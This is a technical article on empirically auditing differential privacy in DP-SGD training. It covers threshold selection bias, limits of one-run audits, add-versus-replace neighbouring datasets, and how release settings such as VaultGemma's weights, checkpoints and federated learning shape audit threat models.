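(Modi and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of models used to choose the threshold, but that can't be right. In an experiment with 200 models on each side, their 75% column gives a direct bound of 3.90. If only the remaining quarter had supplied the counts, even a flawless attack could have shown no more than 2.78.)

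### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

A valid audit chooses its threshold on one set of models, discards them and counts errors on fresh ones, as Jagielski and colleagues did in 2020. Many later audits try every threshold on a single set of models and report the highest ε. Modi and colleagues list as examples *Tight Auditing*, the audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro and by Cebere and colleagues, and two other papers from 2023, by Maddock and colleagues and by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues called the practice "technically not valid" but noted that it had become common.

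A 95% confidence interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time, and an auditor who keeps the best of many intervals tends to pick the misses. With 20 independent intervals, the chance of at least one miss is 64%. Intervals computed at different thresholds on the same scores are not independent, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of thresholds tried. In experiments by Modi and colleagues, it often reduced the bound to almost nothing. Choosing the threshold on separate models worked better, but the bounds still often fell by a factor of 3 to 10.

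The factor by which setting half the models aside lowers a result depends on the size of the audit. With 1,000 models, the Gaussian figure fell from 4.01 to 2.31 and the direct one from 1.44 to 0.89. With 400 models, the Gaussian figure fell from 3.71 to 1.58 and the direct one from 1.07 to 0.18. Much of the loss therefore comes from having fewer models on which to count errors, and a reader can't correct a published figure by dividing it by a fixed number.

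Modi and colleagues prove that combining thresholds, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two to apply, never raises the direct bound above that of the best single threshold.

The same bias arises when an auditor tries several learning rates or canaries and reports only the most revealing result. Modi and colleagues avoided this bias for their training settings by tuning them on models they then discarded.

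### When no Gaussian curve fits

The Gaussian formula is valid only if the error rates of the best possible tests follow a Gaussian curve. Modi and colleagues give a small example in which hiding an intermediate output leaves a curve of another shape. The dataset is a single number d, which is either 0 or 1, and the algorithm has two stages:

1. It draws X from N(0, 1), independently of d.
2. If X is at least 0, it outputs d plus fresh noise from N(0, 1). Otherwise it outputs only the noise.

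An observer who sees only the second output has to distinguish N(0, 1), which results from d = 0, from an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), which results from d = 1. The best test guesses d = 1 when the output exceeds some threshold t. Its error rates are

α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = ½Φ(t) + ½Φ(t − 1).

If a Gaussian curve fitted, there would be one μ for which β = Φ(t − μ) at every t. Differentiating both expressions for β and dividing by the normal density gives the condition

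½ + ½e^(t − ½) = e^(μt − μ²/2).

As t falls towards minus infinity, the left side approaches ½ and the right side approaches 0 for any positive μ, so no μ can satisfy the condition everywhere. Random batches lead to the same mixture, because a record that enters a batch with probability ½ contributes to the output only half the time.

In this example the Gaussian formula underestimates ε at any threshold an auditor would realistically use. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a threshold of 0.5 gives μ = 0.5 and ε = 2.0, and a threshold of 3 gives μ = 0.74 and ε = 3.1. The true ε is about 3.5. The ridge-shaped error surface that Cebere and colleagues designed can produce an overestimate instead, so there is no general rule for correcting a Gaussian estimate.

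Cebere and colleagues had earlier used the Gaussian formula in the hidden state and judged the error negligible in their experiments. They compared the observed error rates with a Gaussian curve for the ConvNet with a canary at every fifth step and for the ridge after 25 steps with σ = 4. The fit was good, which they attribute to a central limit theorem under which the combined leakage of many steps approaches a Gaussian curve. Modi and colleagues object that the theorem's proof relies on access to the intermediate outputs, which a hidden-state auditor does not have.

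For the ConvNet, the approximation is reasonable even without the theorem. If the genuine gradients barely affect the canary's parameter, that parameter's final value is a sum of Gaussian noise terms and a fixed shift, so it is Gaussian.

The ridge is a harder case. At σ = 4, an auditor who learned only which side of the ridge the parameter was on after the first step would have error rates within about 0.03 of the Gaussian curve for μ = 0.25. Yet the true ε would be 0.2, while the Gaussian formula would give 0.9. The far end of the curve determines ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, and even 5,000 models provide almost no information about it.

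### How large an ε a given number of runs can show

With the direct formula, the largest finite estimate from k runs on each side comes from one false positive and no false negatives. Modi and colleagues write it as

ε = ln((1 − δ)k),

which is practically ln k. Doubling the number of runs therefore raises the limit by only 0.69. The table adds the limits for a flawless attack after the usual correction for sampling error, with a 2.5% chance of error for each rate and δ = 10⁻⁵.

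| Runs on each side | One false positive, uncorrected | No errors, direct formula | No errors, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 51 |

Suppose two audits of the same algorithm, both at a theoretical ε of 8, use the direct formula. The audit with 200 runs on each side can't report an ε above 4.0, even if its attack is perfect, while the one with 10,000 runs on each side can come close to 8. The Gaussian formula removes this limit in practice.

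Small counts are also a problem at the other end of the scale. An attack that detects the canary 11 times and raises one false alarm has an uncorrected ε of ln 11, or 2.4. The corrected bound is zero, because one false alarm is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.57, and 11 detections with one as low as 5.49. The result is nearly the same whether these events came from 500 runs or 10,000. An attack that rarely succeeds therefore needs enough runs to produce dozens of detections.

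Pradhan and colleagues found that their bounds on ε were still rising at 2,500 trained models when a record entered each batch with probability 1/16. A low empirical ε for a rarely used record may therefore be partly due to having trained too few models.

### One run against many

Planting many canaries in one run provides many guesses with little computation, but they are not equivalent to guesses from separate runs. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett prove that for some algorithms, a one-run audit's estimate stays below the true ε however many canaries it uses, as the experiments of Steinke and colleagues had suggested.

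They show what goes wrong with three algorithms that offer no privacy at all, so that the true ε is infinite:

- Name and Shame publishes one record, picked at random. An auditor who must guess about many records learns nothing about the rest, so the success rate approaches 50%.
- All or Nothing publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, the expected success rate is 50.5%, because a single run will almost certainly be uninformative.
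- XOR publishes only whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even. DP assumes an adversary who knows every record but one and could work out the last from this. In a one-run audit, coin flips decide all the records, so the auditor does no better than chance.

Abstaining helps with the problem in Name and Shame because the auditor can choose to guess only about the most exposed canaries. The result is tight only if the number of canaries with nearly the worst possible privacy loss grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. Randomised response, which handles each record separately, meets this condition. DP-SGD adds gradients together, so the canaries can obscure one another's effects, as they do in XOR.

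Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD in the setting most favourable to the auditor, with full state and gradient canaries. They trained 1,000 parameters for 100 steps, with a sampling rate of 1/10, a theoretical ε of 2 and no ordinary training data. The auditor made 100 guesses. Over 200 audits, the average bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight.

Sampling error explains only part of the shortfall. An attack that guessed right 88 times in 100, the most that ε = 2 allows, would still yield an ε of about 1.5. Canaries on separate parameters don't interfere with one another, so most of the remaining gap at 0.49 arises because Gaussian noise seldom produces a highly revealing output. Extra canaries give the auditor more extreme scores to choose from, but when several share a parameter, the output reveals roughly how many of them took part, not which ones. Beyond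 a certain number of canaries, that interference outweighs the gain.

Keinan and colleagues reduce the interference by telling the auditor the right answer after each guess. If two canaries share a parameter whose value suggests that only one was included in training, the auditor can infer the status of one from the answer about the other. In a test with a single training step, the bound without this feedback fell once there were more than five canaries per parameter, while the bound with feedback kept rising.

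*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* sets a stricter condition, that a one-run audit must have at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries, and enough canaries for the averages to be stable. DP-SGD adds independent noise to each parameter, so the 68-parameter Housing network would have room for only 68 canaries. The gain from using eight canaries per parameter suggests that sharing noise does less damage than this condition implies, but very small models are still poorly suited to one-run audits.

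These limits apply to audits that count correct guesses and convert the count using ε alone. Xiang and colleagues instead model the mechanism's full curve of error rates, so one-run results from the two approaches are not directly comparable either.

### Adding a record or replacing one

Some audits test whether a record was in the training data, while others test which of two records was in it. The second kind of test is relevant when an attacker already knows that a patient took part in a study and wants to learn the diagnosis. Pradhan and colleagues point out that most DP software, including the widely used library Opacus, calculates ε only for adding or removing a record.

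If every batch includes the record, replacing it can double μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, raising μ from 1 to 2 more than doubles ε, from 4.4 to 10.0. Pradhan and colleagues observe the same effect with random batches, especially when the sampling rate is high and the noise is low. The usual factor of two for ε holds only if δ is also allowed to grow. At the same final δ, a general rule for groups of two records gives an ε of about 11 instead of 10.0, so a direct calculation for DP-SGD is better.

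To test the difference, Pradhan and colleagues first designed a dataset in which all gradients but one were zero, and replaced that one, which had length C, with its opposite. They trained for 500 steps at sampling rates of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and used 25,000 runs for each estimate. The empirical ε exceeded the theoretical value for adding or removing a record and came close to the value for replacing one.

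Pradhan and colleagues then audited models trained on real data. Each estimate used 2,500 models, half trained with one of the two records and half with the other. When they trained only the last layer of a pretrained image model, even input-space canaries gave estimates above the add-or-remove value at high sampling rates. In these tests, the auditor saw only the final model and had replaced one image with a crafted image, the same image with a wrong label, or another natural image. When they trained a network from scratch on the Purchase data, input-space canaries gave estimates below the add-or-remove value, but crafted gradients still gave estimates above it.

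An add-or-remove guarantee with an ε of 4.4 does not cover replacing a record at the same ε. An empirical ε of 6 from a replacement audit therefore doesn't violate the guarantee, but an auditor who compares the two values could mistake the difference for evidence of a bug.

### Equal theoretical ε, different training

Two training runs can have the same theoretical ε and still produce different audit results. Pradhan and colleagues kept the privacy budget fixed and the sampling rate at 1/16 while increasing the number of steps from 500 to 2,500. The longer runs needed more noise per step, and the crafted and natural image canaries became less effective late in training. Raising the clipping norm C also weakened these canaries. Gradient canaries were much less sensitive to these settings, so differences in training settings are a bigger problem when comparing input-space audits than when comparing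 gradient audits.

How training forms batches also matters. The usual privacy accounting assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random, but many developers instead shuffle the data and divide it into batches. Modi and colleagues note that people commonly apply the same ε to shuffled batches, although the proof does not cover them.

The audit used 400 MNIST models for each version. The Gaussian formula, with half of the models used to choose the threshold, gave 1.58 for random batches and 0.62 for shuffled ones. The direct formula, with all the models, gave 1.07 and 1.37. Because changing the statistical method reversed the ranking, the experiment can't show which version leaks more.

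The accounting method can also change the theoretical value. Modi and colleagues use a method based on Rényi divergence, but mention that numerical methods sometimes give a lower theoretical ε for the same training run. A lower theoretical ε makes the same empirical result look tighter.

### What an audit should report

The most useful addition would be the error counts, because a reader could then recalculate ε by another method without training any models. Together with the details on the card that Annamalai and colleagues propose, an audit should state:

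- what the auditor saw, altered and knew, including the starting weights and the contents of the batches
- whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing a record, in both the audit and the theoretical ε
- the theoretical ε, δ and the accounting method, and whether training formed its batches as the accounting assumes
- the number of training runs with and without the canary, the number of canaries per run and how often each one entered a batch
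- whether the runs that supplied the error counts also helped to choose the threshold, the canary or the training settings
- the number of errors of each kind and the confidence level
- the formula that converted the errors into ε, with the direct result next to any Gaussian one
- the highest ε that a flawless attack could have shown with the same runs and formula

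## Which setting matches how private models are trained and released?

Hidden state with input-space canaries most closely matches the case where one organisation trains a model in-house and then releases it. Federated learning is the main exception, because participants receive intermediate models and can tamper with the software that computes their updates. An auditor may still have good reason to choose a less realistic setting, depending on the audit's purpose.

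### What outsiders see and what they can alter

| Deployment | What an outsider sees | What an outsider can alter | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published final weights | The finished model, and often the training recipe | Records that may enter the training data, such as a web page | Hidden state, input space |
| Query-only service | Answers, sometimes with probabilities | The same | Hidden state, input space, with less access |
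| Published checkpoints | The model at some of the steps | The same | Between hidden and full state, input space |
| Federated learning | Each model that reaches the participant's device | The participant's own data, or the whole update if they rewrite the software | Full state, either space |
| Fine-tuning from supplied weights | Whatever the developer releases, and usually the starting weights | Records, and also the starting weights if the outsider supplied them | Hidden state, input space, with a known or chosen start |

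Google's VaultGemma is a well-documented case of published final weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, and proves an ε of at most 2.0, at a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data include web documents, so an outsider could try to plant a canary by posting unusual text online before Google collected the data. The outsider could not set a gradient and would see only the final weights, not the intermediate models from the 100,000 training steps.

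The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people or documents. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count each copy separately. If each copy fits in one sequence, the group rule gives the document an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Testing with a canary that appears once therefore reveals little about the privacy of a text that the mixture repeats. Near and Darais (2023) warn more generally that it can be difficult or impossible to define a meaningful unit of privacy for text, in the draft of the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

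Sinha and colleagues report a memorisation test but no canary audit. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, though every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had produced some. The test would catch a gross failure, but it can't distinguish an ε of 2 from an ε of 5. Including a sequence in training can make an output at most 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2 and 148 times as likely when ε is 5, and a 50-token continuation that was extremely improbable without that sequence stays improbable either way.

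Some developers also publish checkpoints. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 154 for each model in its Pythia series, which it trained without DP. An auditor would learn much less from even that many checkpoints than from the full state, because the noise from all the steps between two checkpoints adds up. VaultGemma's settings illustrate the difference. Its dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 12.7 billion sequences, and a batch holds about 518,000, so a sequence enters roughly four of the 100,000 batches. The table shows what an auditor who knew which four batches could learn if gradients added up, the learning rate stayed constant and the sequence's gradient always had length C in a direction of its own. VaultGemma's σ was about 0.614.

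| Models the auditor sees | μ | ε at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | √4/σ = 3.3 | 25 |
| One every 1,000 steps | √4/(σ√1,000) = 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Only the last | 4/(σ√100,000) = 0.02 | 0.1 |

(The middle row assumes that the four batches fall between different pairs of checkpoints. The first ε exceeds 2.0 because the theoretical value relies on the batches staying secret.)

On these assumptions, publishing a hundred checkpoints weakens privacy somewhat, but far less than publishing every step. However, Google could not advertise the 0.1, because no proof rules out that a real network would preserve a canary's signal in full. The artificial loss functions of Cebere and colleagues and of Annamalai did so under these conditions, with batches of half a million sequences and so little noise.

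A company can also keep the weights and only answer queries. Near and Darais distinguish the one-off release of results from systems that answer new queries about the raw data, where every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. A chatbot trained with DP-SGD belongs to the first kind, though it may look like the second, because training has already used up the budget and answering any number of questions with the finished model is post-processing. Query access stops outsiders from reading individual parameters, which the one-coordinate attack requires. It is less of an obstacle to the usual audits with planted examples, which need only the canary's loss, because a service that returns probabilities reveals that loss. The provider can also shut down a query service but can't recall published weights.

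Federated learning reveals intermediate models by design, and Annamalai and colleagues name it as the exception to their rule that outsiders see only the final model. They list Google's next-word prediction models, which the company trains on people's phones for its keyboard, among the prominent uses of DP. Nasr and colleagues consider full state with input-space canaries a particularly good match for federated learning, though a participant who modifies the app could also insert gradients. The match is imperfect because a phone receives only the models from the rounds it joins, which may be few, and because the audits that Annamalai and colleagues list for federated learning test a guarantee for all of a user's data, so the canary represents a whole user.

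When a model is fine-tuned, the threat model also depends on who supplied the starting weights. Sinha and colleagues offer VaultGemma as a foundation for other people's applications, and anyone who attacks such an application can download the same starting weights and subtract them from the fine-tuned weights. If the supplier is the attacker, the starting weights may contain a backdoor like the one Feng and Tramèr built.

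Sinha and colleagues also warn that private fine-tuning of an ordinary base model protects only the fine-tuning data, so a model labelled "private" may still output data it memorised in pretraining. An audit with canaries in the fine-tuning data would not detect this. If VaultGemma is the base for private fine-tuning, the pretraining and fine-tuning data both have a privacy guarantee, though each has its own ε and possibly its own privacy unit.

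### The case for hidden state and input-space canaries

Modi and colleagues point out that trainers can often enforce this threat model themselves. If they compute their own gradients and publish no checkpoints, outsiders can alter only the data and see only the final model. Trainers usually have to guess what an attacker can do, but they partly control these two limits.

Modi and colleagues also cite Cebere and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues for the view that hidden state with input-space canaries most accurately reflects the practice of private machine learning. Cebere and colleagues support only the hidden-state part of this view. They argue that most realistic deployments have no need to reveal intermediate models, and give publishing a trained model's weights as an example. But their own auditor inserts gradients rather than input-space canaries. They accept that an audit may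 use information no practical attacker would have, and contrast such audits with membership inference attacks that aim to work against real systems.

Boglioni and colleagues describe an auditor who can only insert examples and see the last model as more practical, and they call the assumptions of white-box audits "often far less realistic". Annamalai and colleagues say much the same, but neither group offers evidence from deployments. The view is plausible because of how training works, but no survey of how companies release private models supports it.

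The argument about canaries is also incomplete, because it covers only who could plant one. Most people whose records are in a training set face an attacker who planted nothing. For them, the canary represents the most exposed genuine record, so what matters is whether any genuine record behaves like the inserted gradient, not whether an outsider can reach the training code. A very unusual medical scan might come closer to that than a mislabelled photo of a truck does.

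### Trust assumptions in official guidance

In the December 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines, "threat model" refers to a different set of assumptions, about whom people can trust with sensitive data. The three parties are the data subjects, whom the records describe; the curator, who collects the records; and the consumers, who receive the results. NIST published the final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025.

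In the central model, everyone trusts the curator with the raw data and only the consumers are suspect. A company that trains on its own servers with DP-SGD fits this model. In the local model, people add noise to their own data before handing it over, so they don't have to trust the curator either. This makes the total noise much larger, and Near and Darais note that developers typically don't use the local model for complex tasks such as machine learning.

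These categories don't determine what the auditor sees or what the auditor may alter. A curator in the central model could publish only the final weights or every checkpoint under the same trust assumptions. The draft also has no obvious place for a hostile participant in federated learning, who is both a data subject and an untrusted consumer. It counts data subjects as trusted because they have no reason to harm their own privacy, but a participant may well want to learn about the others.

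Near and Darais say in the draft that the most important consideration is whether the trust assumptions match reality, since a guarantee becomes meaningless if any assumption fails. This rule applies directly to audits. A developer who quoted a smaller ε on the grounds that the checkpoints stay hidden would be adding such an assumption.

### The case for the strongest setting

Engineers save checkpoints to resume interrupted runs and compare settings, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. The theoretical ε already assumes that every intermediate model is published, so a leaked checkpoint would not invalidate the ε a developer has quoted, provided the choice of batches stays secret.

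This argument is weaker when the checkpoints and the raw data are stored in the same place. Near and Darais point out that a breach of the raw data nullifies any guarantee, and a thief who has the data doesn't need a membership inference attack. The argument is stronger when checkpoints are shared more widely than the data, for instance with an outside contractor who evaluates the model.

Future attacks are a better reason for caution. Anyone can save a copy of VaultGemma and attack it ten years from now with methods that don't exist today. Near and Darais recommend DP because it protects against both known and future attacks, and that protection comes only from the proof. A low empirical ε reflects only how today's canaries performed, and Boglioni and colleagues raised some empirical ε values about threefold just by optimising the canary images.

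Weak audits can also make a poor defence look good. Modi and colleagues acknowledge several papers that warn of this, including *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024) by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, whose label-only attack exposed weaknesses in the HAMP defence. Modi and colleagues hold that an empirical ε measures vulnerability to current attacks and is not a formal guarantee. They call it a "moving target", which new audits can only raise. They hope this will push audit and defence designers to respond to each other, and that theorists will try to prove a better bound wherever strong audits keep failing.

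All this is a good reason to quote the theoretical ε, but there is less reason to run every audit in the strongest setting, because a tight audit there gives roughly the same ε as the proof.

### What the audit is for

According to Annamalai and colleagues, the two main goals of auditing are to verify that a guarantee holds in practice and to estimate the actual leakage. Near and Darais want a future standard for DP to cover both, through audits of the implementation and empirical methods for validating the level of privacy. Some researchers estimate leakage to test a proof and others to find out what a real attacker could learn, and these two uses call for different settings.

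To test whether a proof is tight, an auditor should have every power the proof allows, even if it is unrealistic. This means access to the full state and the ability to insert gradient-space canaries. To find out whether a further restriction would permit a better proof, the auditor should give up one power and keep the rest. Cebere and colleagues did this when they hid the intermediate models but still inserted gradients.

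An audit meant to estimate leakage in use should match the conditions of release as closely as possible. Nasr and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more powerful auditor gets stronger results that may apply less to practice. Compute also limits the options. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 chips, and repeating that run a thousand times to count errors would be impractical. A developer training at this scale would have to use a one-run audit and prepare the canaries before training starts.

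The estimate should also be for the algorithm the developer actually uses. Modi and colleagues note that audits have almost entirely targeted DP-SGD, while competing methods such as DP-FTRL have become more popular. Their filter doesn't work with DP-FTRL because that algorithm depends on the order of the records.

Verification needs a different standard of proof. An audit should rarely report that a library breaks its privacy guarantee when it doesn't, and Annamalai and colleagues mention confidence levels from 95% for less critical applications to 99.999% for more critical ones. They go too far in claiming that finding no violation assures programmers, at the chosen confidence level, that the implementation satisfies DP. The confidence level accounts for sampling error, but not for an attack too weak to detect a violation. They recognise this problem elsewhere, when they say that a loose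 audit is of little use for finding bugs if it passes code that leaks twice as much as the proof allows.

### Why inserted gradients can miss the bug

The end-to-end criterion of Annamalai and colleagues requires an audit to leave the program unmodified and judge it only by its output. This criterion also matters most for verification. An audit with gradient-space canaries must change the program to accept a gradient from the auditor, so it doesn't test the code that normally produces that gradient.

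In VaultGemma's training, a document passes through roughly these stages:

1. The software samples documents into the training mixture and packs them into sequences of 1,024 tokens.
2. The data loader picks the sequences for each batch at random, then pads or truncates the batch to a fixed size.
3. The chips compute and clip a gradient for each sequence, spreading the batch over 64 rounds.
4. Each round adds noise to its partial result, and the program combines the rounds to update the model.

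A gradient-space canary enters at the third stage at the earliest. If a faulty loader sometimes gives the same sequence to two chips in one step, that sequence can shift the sum by 2C, and μ for the step doubles. The loader would duplicate a planted text like any other. An inserted gradient would still appear only once, with length C, so the audit would not detect the fault.

The advantage reverses for a fault in the fourth stage. Because variances add, each of the 64 rounds must contribute noise with standard deviation σC/8 for the total to have standard deviation σC. If a programmer divided by 64 instead of 8, the total noise would have an eighth of the intended standard deviation. An auditor who inserts gradients and reads the updates should notice this quickly.

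An end-to-end audit would probably miss the faulty noise. If gradients simply add up, the fault raises μ in the final model from about 0.02 to 0.16 for a sequence that enters four batches. At VaultGemma's δ, this gives an ε of about 1, still below the guaranteed 2.0. Even a perfect attack on the final model would therefore not reveal that the guarantee had failed, although someone who saw the updates could learn far more than the guarantee allows.

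An end-to-end audit can also test other private training methods with little change, because it depends only on what goes into training and what comes out. But in their January 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues found only one tight end-to-end audit of DP-SGD, and it worked only for logistic regression. They suggest making progress first in the two settings that relax a single restriction: the final model with gradient canaries, and intermediate models with planted examples.

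The second of these looks like the better compromise for checking code. A planted example goes through the loader, the gradient computation and the clipping, and the auditor only has to record the noisy updates, without replacing any part of the program. Such an audit could catch both the duplicated sequence and the missing noise, provided the example's gradient is large enough to detect.
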